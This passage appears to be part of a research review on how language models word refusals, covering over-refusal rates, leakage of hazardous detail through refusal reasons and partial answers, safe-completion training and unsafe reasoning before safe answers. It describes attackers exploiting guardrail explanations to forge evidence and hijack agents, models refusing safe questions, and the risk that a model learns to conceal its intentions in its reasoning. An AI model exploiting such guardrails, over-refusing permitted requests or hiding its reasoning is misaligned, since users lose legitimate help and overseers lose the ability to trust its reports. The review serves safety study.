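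This is unsurprising given the training data. The researchers wrote only 14 refusals and matched them to all 8,019 requests in the dataset, so each refusal answered more than 570 requests on average. These have the form of explained refusals, but the text after the apology hardly depended on the request. In the toy example of the training loss, generic reasons like these teach a model little more than a stock apology does. The fine-tuned model also learned to reason before refusing, but another model had written its training examples of reasoning to fit replies that were already fixed.

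The judge was a much larger Qwen model. Barmina and colleagues chose it from three candidates because its ratings of 50 replies agreed best with those of two students, one of them a doctoral student in psychology. Agreement was moderate to substantial. No users took part, so the scores show that the replies contain elements of counselling practice but don't measure whether they help people in distress. The prompt also told the model to include referrals and psychological methods, two of the four things the judge scored, so much of the gain comes from the model following instructions.

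Results on other test sets are hard to reconcile. The fine-tuned model complied with none of SORRY-Bench's unsafe requests, compared with 17.1 per cent for the original model. Yet on XSTest it refused only 17.0 per cent of the unsafe questions, compared with 59.0 per cent for the original, and 3.6 per cent of the safe ones, compared with 13.2 per cent. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the model treats XSTest's unsafe questions as outside the subjects it trained on, but some of those questions are about killing people, and violence was one of the five subjects.

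Another possibility is that the small model that scored XSTest counted supportive replies as answers because they sound helpful. That would make the fine-tuned model look less safe on unsafe questions and less prone to over-refusal on safe ones, which is the pattern in both figures. Replies that give only a rationale cause the same problem for judges that look for a statement of refusal. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether the scoring model made this mistake.

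The long prompt raised the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe questions to 78.5 per cent, but it also raised the rate on safe questions to 24.0 per cent.

### Where rules and users disagree

Developers and users agree that needless refusals are bad and that a refusal shouldn't judge the person who asked. Redirecting the user to something else also fits developers' rules, and participants in controlled experiments rated it higher than a bare refusal.

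Developers' rules and users' choices differ on whether a refusal should include a reason. In its system prompts, Anthropic treated an explanation as annoying in itself, but Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred explained refusals to bare ones, and the Chatbot Arena votes are consistent with that preference. A rule against all explanations removes useful information along with any scolding. A narrower rule that allowed a short reason about the act but no comments on the user would fit the evidence better, though nobody appears to have compared the two rules on real users.

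A second disagreement, over partial answers, is harder to resolve. The same participants liked vague partial answers even better, although those answers never mentioned that anything was missing. Anthropic forbids Claude to give a weakened answer while pretending otherwise, so a company that based its refusal style on users' ratings would reward something close to what Anthropic calls dishonest. Following Chatbot Arena's votes would push a model further, towards answering almost everything, since a refusal on ethical grounds beats an ordinary answer in one of every 25 comparisons.

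A developer whose rules call for short refusals can still train a model on reasons by putting them in its hidden reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. In Kim and Kim's experiments, models trained on bare refusals resisted disguised requests no better than models trained on reasons, and usually worse. Without hidden reasoning, developers face a tradeoff, because fine-tuned models tend to copy the visible style of their examples, and removing the reasons to avoid sounding preachy may also make the model easier to fool.

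## Hazardous information in explanations and rewrites

Besides tone, another argument for short refusals is that an explanation may reveal part of what the developer wanted the model to withhold. Few studies measure this directly. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI agents, partial answers, and the reasoning that some models write before they reply.

### How a reason can give something away

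Suppose parents set up a chatbot for their children and tell it not to explain how to open the biscuit cupboard. The cupboard opens only if someone presses the left hinge while lifting the handle.

| Child's message | Refusal | What the child learns |
|---|---|---|
| How do I open the cupboard? | I can't help with that. Pressing the hinge while you lift the handle would spoil your dinner. | The method |
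| Is it something to do with the hinge? | I can't help with that, because you'd get at the biscuits before dinner. | The guess was right |
| How do I open the cupboard? | I can't help with that until a parent has agreed. | What to claim next time |
| How do I open the cupboard? | I can't help with that. If you fill up on biscuits, you won't want your dinner. | Nothing about the cupboard |

Bare refusals can also confirm a guess. If the chatbot answers "No, that won't work" to every wrong guess and refuses only when the child mentions the hinge, the child can infer the secret without being given a reason. Rewritten texts carry a similar risk, because a cautionary tale about a boy who pressed the hinge, lifted the handle and felt sick all evening still contains the method.

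Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure that could cover all these cases. It compares how confident someone is in the right answer before and after talking to the model:

leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

If the child starts with four equally likely guesses, p(before) is 0.25. A reply that raises the child's confidence in the hinge to 0.9 leaks 0.9 × log 3.6, or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. A refusal that mentions only the spoiled dinner leaves the confidence at 0.25 and leaks nothing. The formula multiplies the logarithm by the final confidence because a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is proportionally as large as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but leaves the person knowing almost nothing.

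The measure applies to a whole conversation, so it includes information that builds up over several replies, none of which looks harmful alone. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence guaranteed to limit this leakage must make the model less useful, because honest and dishonest users often want the same facts. They tested the measure on multiple-choice questions, with a language model as the asker because its confidence in each option is easy to measure. They did not apply it to the reasons given in refusals.

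### The closest measurements

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares rejections with and without reasons, but the rejections go to AI agents. A second model, called a guardrail, checks each action an agent proposes and blocks those the user hasn't authorized. The agent reads the guardrail's message, and so can an attacker trying to hijack the agent. Attacks succeeded 30.3 per cent of the time when the guardrail gave no reasons and 39.3 per cent when it followed hand-written rules for explaining its rejections. An attacker can, for example, learn from a message what evidence the guardrail requires, and then forge it.

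They then had the guardrail practise against an attacker who read every message, and revised its written guidance after each round. Attack success was 31.1 per cent, about the same as with no reasons, and the agent completed 9.8 points more of its legitimate tasks while under attack. The wording of a reason therefore seems to matter a great deal, and developers may need to test it on someone who wants to exploit it before they find a safe version. It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. The attacker here needs to get past a rule, so learning the rule helps a great deal, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a dangerous recipe still doesn't have it after learning why the chatbot refused.

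Studies of chatbots have mostly scored partial answers. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 tasks, each in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions, and gave them to 20 models. Among replies to the ambiguous versions, 52 per cent of direct answers were unsafe. High-level answers that stayed on the risky topic did no better, at 58 per cent, because a general description can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. When the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, only 19 per cent of its answers were unsafe.

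The models chose how to answer and may have been vaguer about riskier requests, so these rates don't show that vagueness makes an answer worse. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also imprecise. On ambiguous requests, its harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 for a single human rater. Outright refusals were too rare for Uppaal and colleagues to report a rate for them, so the study only indirectly suggests a risk in explained refusals that describe the topic in general terms.

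Ordinary refusal scores can't distinguish hazardous partial help from harmless partial help. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of a set of biology requests with both good and bad uses, and gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. That help ranged from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards harmless information. Some graders have stricter rules. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts a reply that declines and then offers general principles as compliance if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. The grading instructions in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) state that a refusal in one part of a reply doesn't cancel harmful content in another.

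Rules like these would catch a reason that leaks substantial hazardous detail, but they would put it in the same category as a full answer. The automatic judge in *SomaliBench Eval* also declined to label 34 of 800 replies, so one of the paper's authors had to label them by hand. No published study appears to have scored the reasons in chatbot refusals for hazardous detail and compared them with bare refusals of the same requests.

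### Safe-completion training

OpenAI has published the most extensive evidence on training a model to limit harmful detail while still being helpful. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, earlier models such as o3 learned to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the request. A request for the same facts could get a full answer if it sounded innocent and a bare refusal if it sounded suspicious. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the reply rather than the request.

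The method builds on deliberative alignment, but the example replies now take one of three forms: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. In one published example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag without being stopped. The reply explains that this is illegal and can have serious consequences, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. It does not indicate the chance of getting caught, which is what the user wanted to know.

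In reinforcement learning, two reward models then score each reply from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 if the reply keeps to the policy, 0 if it breaks it severely and somewhere in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score covers direct help and also indirect help, such as a well-reasoned refusal or a useful alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

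The scores below are invented to show how this would work for the biscuit cupboard.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that mentions dinner and offers a snack | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal whose reason mentions the hinge | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward, so this reward pushes a model towards explaining its refusals. Only the safety score discourages explanations that leak hazardous information. If the safety model failed to detect the hinge and scored the last reply 1, that reply would get a reward of 0.7, and training would favour the leak over the harmless explanation.

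OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe under its policy on crime, from requests for advice on wrongdoing to replies that would materially lower the barrier to harm, for instance by giving a procedure or solving a practical problem. A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but if the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information it could otherwise give.

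OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. It compared the matched pair of smaller models, which differed only in safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime, though OpenAI suggests that the extra failures were probably mild. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

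Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all of which concerned illicit behaviour. The helpfulness figures exclude ties.

| Reviewers' verdict | Matched model, refusal training | Matched model, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Reply is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

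The remaining unsafe replies were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. On the same prompts, the matched models were equally safe, and the new method raised helpfulness by about half a point.

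These comparisons can't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because safe completion also adds alternatives and partial answers. They show that a model can explain more and help more without becoming less safe overall, at least when training penalizes harmful detail by severity. The method doesn't eliminate unsafe answers, though. Uppaal and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 had answered an ambiguous request unsafely, it could often identify from the request alone that it should have limited its answer or refused.

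### What phrase counts miss in rewritten text

Maini and colleagues checked SafeLM's training text by listing about 50 phrases, such as "money laundering" and "voter suppression", for each of 14 kinds of harm and using a search index to count how often they occurred per million tokens. Web pages with lower harm scores contained fewer of these phrases. Rewriting also lowered the count significantly, although the paper shows the rates only in charts and gives no overall percentage. The researchers add that the count shouldn't reach zero, because a text that explains a sensitive subject has to mention it.

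A phrase count measures vocabulary, which is a poor guide to hazardous information. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline" and "give up", so an article that urges readers to call a suicide hotline looks more harmful. The count can also miss a hazardous instruction such as "lift the handle while pressing the hinge", which contains no phrase that such a list would include. The rewriting prompts asked for careful wording and for the original facts to be kept, so the count would fall whether or not the dangerous facts survived.

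A better check is to train a model on the rewritten text and then try to extract the facts from the model. Li, Tang and colleagues did this with invented drugs and found that the warnings revealed the facts.

RefuseWeb needs a similar check, because its guidelines did not mention keeping dangerous methods out of the user's request or the refusal. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the whole conversation, including the user's lines, so it could learn as much from a dangerous detail in the request as from one in the refusal.

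### Unsafe detail in the reasoning

A model that reasons before it refuses may work through the dangerous details first and then send the user a harmless apology. The risk depends on who can read the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it, and *ReasoningShield* (2025) notes that commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 also showed their reasoning. Developers may also store the reasoning in logs or pass it to other software.

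Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, measured how often unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer. They gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from collections of harmful requests and attacks. Two language models scored the reasoning and the answer separately, from 1 to 5, on each of 20 safety principles. Either part counted as unsafe if its average score on any principle was 4 or more. Unsafe reasoning came before a safe answer in 0.02 per cent of cases for GPT-OSS-20B (about 8 prompts), 0.08 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.49 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.05 per cent for DeepMath-Zero-7B (about 1,250).

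Such cases are rare in most models and most common in small open ones. In all 15 models, the reasoning was more harmful on average than the answers, but the largest gap was less than 0.03 points on the five-point scale. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarizes 2025 studies that also found reasoning more harmful than answers.

Developers could screen the reasoning before anyone sees it, but current tools are worse at this than at screening answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 screening models on 5,000 sets of requests, reasoning and answers. Fourteen of them did best on requests, next best on answers and worst on reasoning. The best model's F1 score was 86.1 for answers and 84.3 for reasoning, while WildGuard's was 69.9 for answers and 59.6 for reasoning. When the models had to quote the words that justified their verdicts, even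 the best scored below 15 per cent for overlap with the annotators' choices. A tool like this might flag an unsafe explanation but could not reliably show which words to remove.

*HarmThoughts* (2026) argues for labelling each step of the reasoning, because a model may start by refusing and then gradually reason its way into complying. OpenAI's safe-completion reward does not cover the reasoning, since both reward models see only the request and the final reply. Developers have a reason to leave the reasoning out, as a model that loses reward for what it writes in its reasoning might learn to conceal its intentions there.

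Li and colleagues instead shifted the activations of three open models during use, away from patterns typical of unsafe text. On 2,000 new prompts, one model's cases of unsafe reasoning fell from 237 to 54, but its general ability dropped noticeably. Another model's cases fell from 354 to 197, and it kept 97.7 per cent of its score on general tests.

### Specific reasons and safeguards

Request-specific reasons reduced over-refusal the most in Kim and Kim's experiments, but they also leave the most room to reveal hazardous information. The tradeoff is smaller if a reason is specific about the act and its victims but omits how the act works, since users already know what they asked for. In an example from *SpecEval* (2025), a user wants a deceptive message to a named person, and Claude 3.7 refuses and lists parts of the scheme, such as impersonation and phishing. The list mostly names what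 the user had already described. Kim and Kim did not test these kinds of detail separately, so it is unknown whether reasons limited to the act and its victims would reduce over-refusal as much.

Sometimes a refusal can't explain the harm without revealing the method. If someone asks why a dangerous procedure keeps failing, a warning about the step that makes it work also answers the question. Uppaal and colleagues found that models were less consistently safe on requests for explanation and troubleshooting than on requests for step-by-step plans, perhaps because an explanation can help a wrongdoer without looking like instructions. The extended refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues used to make models resist tampering begin with an overview of the topic, which creates more opportunity to reveal hazardous information than a short reason does.

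The simplest safeguard is to name the harm and leave out the method. Developers can put this instruction in the prompt that generates their training refusals, but nobody appears to have tested it on chatbots. The rise in attacks under hand-written rules is a reason to test it before relying on it. Man and colleagues also told their guardrail never to state a condition that someone can meet just by claiming to, which is a useful rule for hiding the boundary. Under that rule, the biscuit chatbot shouldn't mention a parent's permission.

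Maini and colleagues required every sentence to be safe when read alone, but they did not test the effect of this rule. It would catch a refusal that gives a whole hazardous method in one sentence. It would miss a text that splits the method across sentences that are each safe alone, so someone also has to check the text as a whole.

Screening replies has more evidence behind it, since OpenAI's graded safety score is a form of screening during training. Developers could also screen refusals before using them as training data. Because the tools are poor at locating the unsafe words in a flagged refusal, the safest repair may be to cut the whole reason and keep only the statement declining the request.

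Developers could use bare refusals for only the gravest topics and explain the rest. The closest test of this is the guardrail that gave no reasons, and nobody seems to have tried the mixture on a chatbot. The drawback is that bare refusals gave most of Kim and Kim's models the weakest protection against disguised requests, which do the most damage on the gravest topics. Hidden reasoning can reduce this weakness, as long as it stays hidden. The model should also refuse wrong guesses in the same words as right ones, so that its refusals don't reveal which guesses are right.
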